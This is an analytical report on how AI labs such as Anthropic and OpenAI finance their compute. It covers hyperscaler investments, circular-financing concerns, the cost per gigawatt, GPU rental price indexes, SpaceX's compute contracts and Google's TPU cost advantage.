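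Anthropic had drawn nothing from Google's facility by June 30. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google then bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the IPO in November, which under the agreement cut the facility from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic received the money sooner and without meeting the facility's conditions, but Google's total offer did not change.

Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and the full $15 billion facility would raise that to $33 billion. Its older investments include $6.2 billion of interest-free loans that have not converted into shares because Amazon would have owned more than 12% of Anthropic. When these loans fall due, Amazon can ask for cash or subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

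These sums are small compared with Anthropic's compute contracts. The $35 billion that the two companies offered in the spring, in addition to their share purchases, would cover about half of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September 30.

### Oracle's $300 billion contract

Oracle is raising money to build data centres for OpenAI. Investors who buy ordinary Oracle bonds have to judge Oracle's whole business, and Oracle owes them interest even if OpenAI pays late. OpenAI benefits from Oracle's longer record as a borrower, while Oracle's shareholders bear much of the risk that OpenAI cannot pay.

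On November 20, 2026, Oracle wrote on X that it had "secured all the funding we need" to fulfil the contract. Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle had completed a $20 billion sale of debt and shares earlier that month. Oracle also said vendor financing (credit from its suppliers) was in place and further talks with suppliers were "just additional options". It added that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong, but did not say which reports it meant.

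OpenAI has agreed to pay Oracle $300 billion over the life of the contract, so Oracle does not need that much in advance. As each site opens, OpenAI's payments can help finance the next one. Oracle's claim is therefore plausible, but Oracle made it in a social media post, without breaking down the money or addressing whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle could have enough money to finish every building and still lose heavily if OpenAI runs short of money.

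Oracle expects positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment, only in the second half of its 2028 financial year, which ends in May 2028. This suggests that it will depend on outside money until then. It is aiming for more than $30 billion of free cash flow the following year. Its campus in Abilene is nearly complete, and it said it would hand over the first Nvidia Vera Rubin racks at its next large site, Shackelford, within weeks.

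Epoch AI projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate. A lab that rents from one of these companies may therefore depend on the bond market even if it has no loan of its own.

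### Selling shares

OpenAI and Anthropic can also raise money by selling shares. Shareholders have no right to repayment, and the lab can usually spend the money on whatever it needs, including deposits and short-term compute. A large cash balance also reassures lenders and landlords that the lab can pay its rent.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), a small news site. That is about 2.4 times its $50 billion compute budget for the year. Anthropic raised money three times in 2026, twice from private investors and once through its IPO. The table combines company announcements with figures from Smalera's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

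| Share sale | Date | Money for the lab | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private round | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic's Series G | February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| Anthropic's Series H | May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| Anthropic's IPO and private placement | November 2026 | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

The higher a lab's valuation, the less of the company it has to sell to pay for compute. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in November, but would have had to sell nearly a quarter to raise the same sum at its February valuation. OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking from private investors to $1.25 trillion. That is still well above its March valuation, but OpenAI will have to sell more of the company for each dollar it raises than at the valuation it previously sought.

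Some of the Series H money may already appear in the previous section's table. Smalera says the round included $15 billion that hyperscalers had promised earlier. Google's and Amazon's spring purchases also total $15 billion, so adding them to the $65 billion could count the same money twice. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part in the round.

Anthropic received $91.6 billion from its public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The widely reported total of $119.5 billion also includes about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

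Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion. With the IPO proceeds, and ignoring anything it has earned or spent since, it would have about $248 billion. That is three and a half times its compute and lease payments for the year from October 2026, but only about 55% of what it expects to owe before the end of 2030, so customers or new investors will have to supply the rest.

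### Is the financing circular?

Critics say suppliers are paying for their own sales. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the $10 billion on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company can report $10 billion of revenue even though neither company has received anything from an outside customer. It can also report a profit on its shares if the lab's valuation rises. Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on its holdings in private companies in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from Anthropic. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, a stake worth more than $300 billion at the IPO price, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

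These deals could make demand for compute look stronger than it is, leading suppliers to build too much. If a lab then failed, its supplier would lose both a customer and an investment. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support all the financing. Anthropic warns investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest".

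One defense of this financing is that companies often help customers buy their products. Car makers, for example, lend money to car buyers. Epoch AI calls Broadcom's and Google's guarantees "vendor-supported financing" and stresses that most of the cash comes from outside investors, who are free to refuse. Broadcom backed $30 billion in the first chip vehicle but did not have to put up that money itself. The chips also do useful work, and the lab can pay for them if enough customers want that work.

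The two explanations can look the same while a lab is growing. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether customers' money covers the compute bill. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue a year later. Rijo reports that in the third quarter of 2026 it had $17.0 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million. Customers were therefore paying for nearly all its costs, including close to $10 billion of compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Google and Amazon are simply buying their own services through Anthropic.

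OpenAI's accounts for 2025 fit the critics' description better. According to figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. Cape Fear Advisors notes that nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, which is both a supplier and an investor. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than its total revenue, and needed investors' money to do so. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February 2026, so its accounts for this year may be quite different.

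Revenue can also be partly circular if suppliers are among the buyers. Cloud marketplaces, where companies such as Amazon sell Claude to their own customers, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon is an outside customer, but Amazon is not one when it uses Claude in its own products. Two of OpenAI's investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, accounted for only about 9% of its revenue in 2025.

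Investors who have nothing to sell to the labs provide another check. They supplied most of the money in Anthropic's IPO, while the seven companies in the private sale provided about 22%. The B lenders in the first chip vehicle also accepted the risk of an Anthropic default without Broadcom's guarantee, but they required 8.5% interest. If lenders increasingly finance chips at similar rates without a supplier's support, the case for ordinary vendor finance will be much stronger. Nvidia plans to attract more than $500 billion through six financial companies that are meant to judge the chips' value independently. If these companies demand guarantees, that would suggest the labs' promises are not enough on their own.

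What a lab can do with a supplier's money also matters. Anthropic can spend the money from Google's share purchases with any supplier. Amazon, however, releases its facility as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones in their commercial agreements, so the facility looks more like a discount given in exchange for shares. Broadcom's notes are the most circular, because Anthropic can use them only to pay rent to Broadcom and no cash changes hands. Anthropic said it did not expect to issue any before the IPO. If it later pays with notes because its revenue no longer covers the rent, Broadcom will be financing its own customer's payments in the way critics describe.

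## What determines the price of a unit of compute?

Cloud companies usually price compute by the GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. Over a chip's working life, its owner must charge enough to cover the costs of equipment, buildings, electricity and financing. In any one month, though, the price depends mainly on how many chips are available and how strong demand is.

### The cost of a gigawatt

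Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of compute costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Its model describes a typical site that a large American cloud company owns and fills with a gigawatt of Nvidia GB200 servers. To combine the two costs, Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly cost that includes a return on the money invested, multiplying the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the longer-lived building by 0.13. With the running cost added, the total is about $8.5 billion a year.

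Servers account for 60% of the annual cost, or about $5.1 billion. Running costs make up another 11%, and the network, the building, substations and land make up the remaining $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's factors imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion goes to servers and networking and $14 billion to everything else. The research firm Bernstein has a similar split. It attributes close to a third of the spending to mechanical and electrical systems, including about 6% for generators and turbines and 5% for transformers, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

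The price of the servers depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that memory prices rose sixfold in a year.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute at these sites. Epoch AI assumes that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other equipment add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On these assumptions, the bill is about $590 million a year, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only 7%. The equipment and building cost about $630 million a month, even when idle. Waiting an extra month for a grid connection therefore costs more than a year's electricity, which helps explain why developers are willing to build their own gas plants.

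### Interest and residual value

A standard formula gives the equal yearly payment that repays a loan with interest:

payment = C·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

C is the amount borrowed, r the annual interest rate and n the number of years. For $38 billion over five years at 6%, the payment is 38 × 0.06 / (1 − 1.06^−5), or about $9.0 billion a year. At 12% it is $10.5 billion. Doubling the rate roughly doubles the interest over the five years, from $7.1 billion to $14.7 billion, but the owner repays the same $38 billion either way. Running costs bring the totals to $9.9 billion and $11.4 billion a year, a difference of about 15%.

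That calculation assumes the chips and building are worth nothing after five years. If they have a residual value R, the owner has less to recover from customers, and each payment falls by R·r / ((1 + r)^n − 1). The table shows the yearly cost of the same gigawatt, including $0.9 billion in operating costs.

| Value after five years | Yearly cost at 6% | Yearly cost at 12% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
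| Nothing | $9.9 billion | $11.4 billion | 15% |
| $10 billion | $8.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 21% |
| $20 billion | $6.4 billion | $8.3 billion | 30% |

Residual value lowers the cost but makes the interest rate matter more, because the owner pays interest on the full $38 billion while recovering only part of it from customers. It also explains why Epoch AI's own total is $8.5 billion rather than $9.9 billion. At 6% interest, the lower figure amounts to assuming the site is still worth about $8 billion after five years, which is reasonable for a building that will outlast its first chips.

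Actual interest rates vary at least as widely as in this example. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan for capacity that Meta had backed, but about 10% on bonds that relied on CoreWeave alone (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*). By November, buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). At 15%, the gigawatt with no residual value would cost $12.2 billion a year, 23% more than at 6%.

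Lenders usually cover 70% to 80% of the cost of the chips. Shareholders supply the rest and expect a higher return because lenders are repaid first. If a supplier borrows 75% at 5.9% and its shareholders want 20% on the remainder, its overall cost of capital is about 9.4%.

A supplier that pays more for capital must charge more or earn less. In a model by Nishball and colleagues, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%. The neocloud would have to raise its prices by about 11% to restore its original margin.

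### From yearly cost to hourly price

The roughly 478,000 GB200s in a one-gigawatt site provide 4.2 billion chip-hours a year. Dividing Epoch AI's $8.5 billion by that number gives a cost of about $2.03 per chip-hour. With no residual value, the cost would be $2.37 at 6% interest and $2.73 at 12%.

Some suppliers probably have higher costs than this. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a neocloud renting out the slightly newer GB300 for an average of $2.36 an hour over six years could pay its lenders but would only break even or make a small loss. Neoclouds are likely to pay more than hyperscalers for equipment and data-centre space, and server prices have risen with the price of memory.

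These hourly costs assume that a customer pays for every hour. If the owner could rent out its chips only 80% of the time, it would have to charge $2.54 an hour to recover the same $8.5 billion. A minimum-spend contract passes this risk to the lab. A lab that pays $2.50 for every hour but uses the chips only half the time pays $5.00 for each hour of use.

The price also includes the owner's profit. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimates that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, and that a five-year contract at $2.00 an hour would give a gross margin of roughly 35%. Those figures work out to a margin of 30% of the price, or a 43% markup over cost. In the same interview, he and his host put the rent on a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. Epoch AI's figure for the cost of a gigawatt, $8.5 billion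 a year, already includes a normal return. If that figure is right, between 15% and 35% of the rent is profit beyond that return.

Suppliers that charge the same hourly price can still cost a lab different amounts. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) adds the cost of storage, networking, technical support, setup and lost time to the hourly price. Failures are especially expensive in training, because one broken machine can stop a job that uses thousands of chips. If the job saves its progress every hour and takes 15 minutes to restart, a failure wastes 45 minutes on average, so one a day would add about 3% to the cost of the run. For large training jobs, Nanos and colleagues find that the total cost is 5% to 15% lower with the best-rated suppliers than with the next tier at the same hourly price. The gap almost disappears for inference on single servers,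 because the system can send a customer's request to another machine if one fails.

### Contract length and volume

Short contracts usually cost more per hour because the owner has to find another customer when they end. Nishball and colleagues put the price of a GB300 in July 2026 at about $4.00 an hour on a six-year contract. In their model, the same chip starts at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract, but the price falls as newer chips arrive.

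If the one-year price fell by 20% annually, a customer who renewed every year would pay an average of $4.15 over the six years, only slightly more than the customer with the long contract. The yearly renter would pay more in the first three years and less in the last three, and could leave at any renewal.

Setup time adds to the disadvantage of short contracts. If engineers need two weeks to get a cluster working properly, that takes up 15% of a three-month rental but only about 1% of a three-year one.

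Prices do not always follow this pattern. In April 2026 the data company Silicon Data found that long contracts could cost more than renting on demand, because some customers would pay extra to guarantee chips later (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Silicon Data's later figures show short-term prices rising fastest. Between May and November, the price of renting a B200 rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on one-year contracts and 14% on two-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. One likely reason is that customers expected the shortage to ease within two years and would not lock in the full increase.

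Suppliers also ask for payment in advance. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes prepayments above 20% on contracts of four years or more, which were unusual before 2026. By July, some neoclouds wanted customers to prepay an entire one-year contract. For a lab whose capital costs 10% a year, paying for the year upfront instead of monthly adds about 5% to the real price. The supplier can use the prepayment to buy the chips and borrow less.

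The largest customers have several advantages. AI labs often sign four- or five-year contracts for 50 to 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. One such contract saves a neocloud from having to find dozens of smaller customers and lets it borrow more cheaply against the promised rent. Labs also have engineers who can run the machines without the supplier's software. Sometimes a hyperscaler rents the chips from the neocloud and resells the capacity to the lab. The neocloud can then borrow based on the hyperscaler's credit, but the hyperscaler keeps some of the revenue.

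Buying in volume is less of an advantage when supply is short. In early 2026, half the suppliers that SemiAnalysis approached for as few as 64 H100s or H200s had sold out completely. Customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on the spot market, several times what such chips cost to own and run.

### The H100 rental index

The best public record of contract prices is SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 rental prices. Every month the firm surveys more than 100 suppliers, buyers and sellers of compute, publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and checks the results against actual transactions. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these transactions itself and sells more detailed price data, so it has good access to the market but also a commercial interest in it.

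The prices below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and assume that the customer prepays 25%.

| Period | Price per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
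| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The price fell 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose almost 40% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026. The latest published range, for April, is slightly higher. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to growing use of AI agents, particularly coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and to image and video generation. Memory shortages also limited supply by making new servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay or cancel orders.

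Someone who looked only at advertised prices could have missed the increase, because on-demand suppliers tend to leave their prices alone for months while the number of free chips changes. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines contract prices with prices from cloud companies and online marketplaces, fell slightly over the same five months, from $2.84 to $2.80.

More recent H100 prices come from other indexes, so they don't continue the table's series. The trading platform Ornn put the H100 price at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. In mid-October, an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

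By the end of November, there were signs that the price increase was reversing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. Parekh reported that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and GB200) by nearly 30%. He thought that chips returned by Anthropic and new restrictions on Chinese companies could add to the supply. But the average B200 price for November was still well above May's.

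When prices move this quickly, the date a lab signs a contract can matter as much as the contract's length. A lab that rented 100,000 H100s for a year at the March price would pay about $570 million more than one that had signed in October. A five-year contract would lock in such a difference for five years. Patel argues that labs with old long-term contracts gain a large cost advantage when prices rise, because their competitors have to rent at the current rate. If prices fall, labs with old contracts pay more than newcomers.

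### How quickly do chips lose their value?

The useful life of a chip affects its annual cost more than the interest rate does. The gigawatt of capacity in Epoch AI's estimate would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years, and $7 billion if it lasted seven. Companies also have to choose how many years to spread the purchase price over in their accounts, which is called depreciation. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were using too many years, making their profits look higher. Spreading a $24 billion purchase over three years reduces profit by $8 billion a year, while spreading it over six reduces profit by $4 billion a year.

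The case for fast depreciation rests on how quickly chips improve. Patel, who disagrees with Burry, illustrates the argument with approximate figures. Every two years, Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips and raises the price by 50% to 100%. The same work then costs about half as much on the new chip, so the rent on the old one has to halve to compete. An H100 that rented for $2.00 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1.00 in 2026 and about $0.70 in 2027. SemiAnalysis's own performance figures support this view. It reports that Blackwell chips generate 30 times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that AI models process) per second as the H100's generation did a year earlier, though some of that gain probably comes from better software.

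Patel answers that customers cannot buy as many new chips as they want. When new chips are scarce, the rent on an old one depends on how much a customer can earn with it. Better models can raise those earnings without any change to the chip. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much more capable than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 can produce more tokens and each can be more useful. Suppose a chip produces 1 million tokens an hour, which sell for $3. If a new model lets it produce 3 million an hour that sell for $2 per million, its hourly revenue rises to $6.

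This works only if output grows faster than token prices fall. In the example, revenue would fall back to $3 if the new tokens sold for $1 per million. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. GPU rents rose anyway, and Phillips concludes that lasting profits are unlikely soon.

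Falling token prices do not necessarily reduce the revenue from a unit of compute, because chips also produced more tokens. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than computing power, and the figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* imply that each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. Token prices would have had to fall by more than 43% to reduce the revenue from a fully used unit. A smaller fall would probably have reduced the revenue from an H100, since newer chips account for part of the improvement.

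Older chips may also be used for work that does not need the best hardware. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, which sells GPU price data, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, extend the useful life of older GPUs. It calculates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. But cheap models could also reduce the revenue from every chip. SemiAnalysis says H100s can still offer the best value for some training jobs.

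Rental prices so far don't fully support either side. According to the title of Patel's interview, an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago, but his firm's index was lower in April 2026 than in early 2023. Even so, $2.40 is more than twice the $1.00 expected for 2026 under the fast-depreciation argument. Prices fell steadily until late 2025 and then rose sharply, which suggests that scarcity mattered more than the age of the chip, so Burry could still be right if a lasting surplus develops. However, some customers have renewed H100 contracts until 2028, when the design will be six years old. These renewals are better evidence of a long useful life than a few months of high spot prices, because the customers have agreed to keep paying after much faster chips arrive.

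## Do some labs pay less for compute than others?

Some labs almost certainly pay less than others, but the real gaps are probably smaller than headline comparisons suggest. A fair comparison requires contracts that match on chip type, length, date and what the fee covers, and no two public contracts match on all four. The closest are those SpaceX signed with rival labs in May and June 2026.

### SpaceX's customers

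SpaceX rents out chips at Colossus 1 and 2. It disclosed in its IPO prospectus that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Google will pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and related components, according to a report on a SpaceX filing by The Next Web, a technology news site. At 730 hours a month, Anthropic's rate is $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google's is $11.46. Frenette (2026) pointed out the gap in *Why One AI Giant Is Paying ~2.2X per GPU More*.

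SpaceX disclosed its deals with Anthropic and Google within weeks of each other. Both cover chips at the same location and run until mid-2029 with a 90-day exit clause, but the chips differ. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, where Epoch AI counts 200,000 chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and only 30,000 newer Blackwells. Anthropic's other 95,000 or so chips are in Colossus 2. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, described these as GB200 capacity in a post quoted in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Epoch AI presumes that all of Google's chips are Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e).

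| Customer | Monthly fee | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | H100e | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $920 million | 110,000 | $11.46 | 278,000 | $4.53 |
| Anthropic (June terms) | $1,250 million | 325,000 | $5.27 | 516,000 | $3.32 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Google pays 117% more than Anthropic per GPU but only 37% more per H100-equivalent (H100e), so most of the per-GPU gap comes from the type of chip.

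H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but customers also pay for memory, so another way to adjust for chip type is to compare each fee with the market price of the same chips. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis survey prices from August 2025 of $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. If half of Anthropic's Hoppers are H200s, its whole mix would have cost about $2.16 per GPU-hour at those prices, and it pays 2.4 times that. Google pays 3.5 times the survey price if it is getting GB200s, which is about 40% more than Anthropic on this measure, or 2.9 times if it is getting GB300s, which is about 20% more. Epoch AI lists a block of exactly 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, which suggests that Google is getting GB300s and that the smaller gap is correct, although the match may be a coincidence.

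Several things could explain the remaining 20% to 40%. Anthropic rented three times as many chips as Google and took a whole building of older ones, which might have earned it a discount. Google's fee may cover more of the surrounding equipment. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) reports that Google can also leave if SpaceX misses a September 30 delivery deadline, and SpaceX may have charged for that protection. Google's stake in SpaceX, which Frenette puts at about 6%, explains very little, because only about six cents of each extra dollar would come back to Google.

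Urgency helps explain why both customers pay so much, but not why Google pays more than Anthropic. Sean Cray, an analyst at Moody's, said SpaceX could charge a premium to customers who needed computing power immediately (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*). Anthropic's $3.32 was well above April's market price of about $2.40 for a one-year H100 rental. Google agreed to pay more than Anthropic even though it had to wait until October for its chips.

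The contract with Reflection AI, a startup that develops open models, adds little to the comparison because the number of chips is not public. Reflection is renting GB300s at Colossus 2 for $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts from this contract and another one, depending partly on whether SpaceX charges it a rate closer to Anthropic's or to Google's. At Anthropic's rate per GPU, $150 million would rent 39,000 chips, which is probably too many because most of Anthropic's chips are older. At Anthropic's and Google's rates per H100e, it would rent between 18,000 and 25,000 GB300s. These estimates assume a price, so they cannot show what Reflection pays per chip.

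Anthropic's new capacity from SpaceX probably costs more per chip than its June rate. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the S-1, reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. The S-1 does not give a new chip count. The additional $1.85 billion a month would rent about 480,000 chips at the June rate per GPU, or about 220,000 at Google's rate. If the 480,000 were Blackwells, they would equal 1.2 million H100e. Together with the Colossus 2 chips that Anthropic and Google had already reserved, they would take up about 1.7 million of the 1.8 million H100e that Epoch AI expects at Colossus 2 by early 2027. That would leave almost nothing for Reflection or for SpaceX's own models, so Anthropic is probably getting fewer chips at a higher rate, unless SpaceX is expanding faster than Epoch AI forecast.

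Even the June rate was probably high for Anthropic. SpaceX's third-quarter report shows about $5.03 billion of revenue from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on short-term compute for the same quarter at $5.0 billion, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute. Anthropic pays a premium for short-term compute, so the lowest known price at SpaceX is likely well above what Anthropic pays Amazon or Google.

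### Spending per gigawatt

The other common comparison divides each lab's cloud spending for 2025, as reported in the press, by the capacity of its whole fleet at the end of the year. OpenAI's reported spending was $16.3 billion for 1.9 gigawatts, or $8.6 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's was $6.8 billion for an estimated 1.4 gigawatts, or $4.9 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI's compute looks 77% more expensive by this measure.

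The main problem is that the spending figures cover all of 2025, while the capacity figures are for the last day of the year. A lab that starts renting a gigawatt in December pays for only one month of it, but the whole gigawatt counts in the year-end total. This makes a large difference because both labs grew so fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI went from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e during the year, and Anthropic from 209,000 to 1.19 million.

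If both labs had added the same amount each month, OpenAI would have paid an average of $1.75 per H100e-hour and Anthropic $1.11. But if all of Anthropic's new capacity had arrived at once in early October, Anthropic would also have paid $1.75. Its growth was probably less sudden than that, but Amazon's Trainium2 campus in Indiana, which Epoch AI puts at more than 600 megawatts in late 2025, could account for a large late increase. (Epoch AI's figure for the start of the year is itself an estimate based on Anthropic's spending, so this calculation is only a rough test.)

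The cost of providing a gigawatt is another reason to doubt the $4.9 billion figure. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a gigawatt of Nvidia servers at about $8.5 billion a year. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an online essay, puts it at $9 billion to $11 billion. If Anthropic had used 1.4 gigawatts all year, its suppliers would have charged roughly half what Nvidia capacity costs to provide. Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper, but probably not by that much.

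Differences in chip efficiency explain only a little of the gap. About half of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, which does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells. Comparing spending per year-end H100e instead of per gigawatt reduces the gap from 77% to 64%.

The two labs also account differently for the chips that cloud companies use to run their models. Anthropic's spending includes these chips, which Epoch AI estimates made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, while OpenAI's spending excludes them. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could still include Microsoft's chips, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely. In that case, OpenAI may have paid for only about 1.5 gigawatts, which would raise its spending per gigawatt to $10.7 billion and widen the gap between the two labs.

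The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic comes from OpenAI's memo, and Epoch AI's range around it implies that Anthropic spent between $3.6 billion and $6.8 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity to make its own lead look larger, Anthropic spent less than $4.9 billion per gigawatt. Growth late in the year could explain most of the gap between the labs, and cheaper chips could explain some of the rest, but annual totals are not detailed enough to separate the two effects.

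### What Google saves with its own chips

Google runs much of its AI work on its own TPUs, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on that compute. Some commentators claim that labs using Nvidia chips therefore pay four to six times as much as Google for the same compute.

Chip prices alone cannot produce an advantage that large, because a data centre has other costs. In Epoch AI's model, servers account for $5.1 billion of the $8.5 billion that a gigawatt costs each year. Even if Google got its servers free, it would still pay $3.4 billion for everything else, so its advantage would be only 2.5-fold.

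*Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* gives a more realistic limit. It estimates that a gigawatt of compute contains about $20 billion of Nvidia servers. If Nvidia's margin of about 70% applied to all of that, $14 billion would be profit, or $2.8 billion a year over five years. This is about a quarter of what a customer would pay a year for the gigawatt, so switching to another company's chips would save at most that much. The actual saving would be smaller because Nvidia does not make every part of the server, and Google has to pay Broadcom and other suppliers for its TPUs.

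That limit assumes that a gigawatt of TPUs does the same work as a gigawatt of Nvidia chips, but TPUs may do more. In *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025), Anthropic announced plans to use up to one million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt" of capacity. One reader of the essay compared these chips with OpenAI's site in Abilene, which has about 400,000 GB200s in one gigawatt. If the TPUs are the latest model, a million of them have about 2.3 times the combined 8-bit speed of the Abilene chips. If they need 1.5 gigawatts, the advantage per gigawatt falls to about 1.5-fold. For the TPUs that Google had installed by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the advantage over OpenAI's mix of Nvidia chips was 7%.

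SemiAnalysis compares cost per chip instead of per gigawatt, and Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200. The TPU is slightly slower, so the saving for the same amount of arithmetic is about 39%, a 1.6-fold advantage. This can be consistent with the essay's 25% limit, because a TPU seems to draw less power than a GB200 and so needs a smaller share of the building.

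The advantage is larger if we compare Google's internal cost with the price other labs pay to rent Nvidia chips, because the rent includes a cloud company's profit. If profit makes up 15% to 35% of the rent, Google's total advantage is 1.9-fold to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI similarly estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than half the cloud price of Nvidia chips, or under $1 per H100e-hour.

Google would have a fourfold cost advantage only under the most favourable assumption at every step. It would have to save the full 25% on hardware, get twice as much compute from each gigawatt, and avoid paying a cloud provider's 35% profit margin. Its cost would then be 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.65, or about 24% of what its rivals pay. Even these assumptions would not give it a sixfold advantage.

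Labs that rent TPUs from Google do not necessarily get them at DeepMind's cost. Google can keep part of the saving as profit, and it has less reason to offer discounts when compute is scarce. In Anthropic's announcement, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, attributed Anthropic's choice to the "strong price-performance" of TPUs, but he had an interest in promoting them. Anthropic keeps renting more TPUs, which is better evidence that they are good value, although it may also be taking whatever chips it can get.

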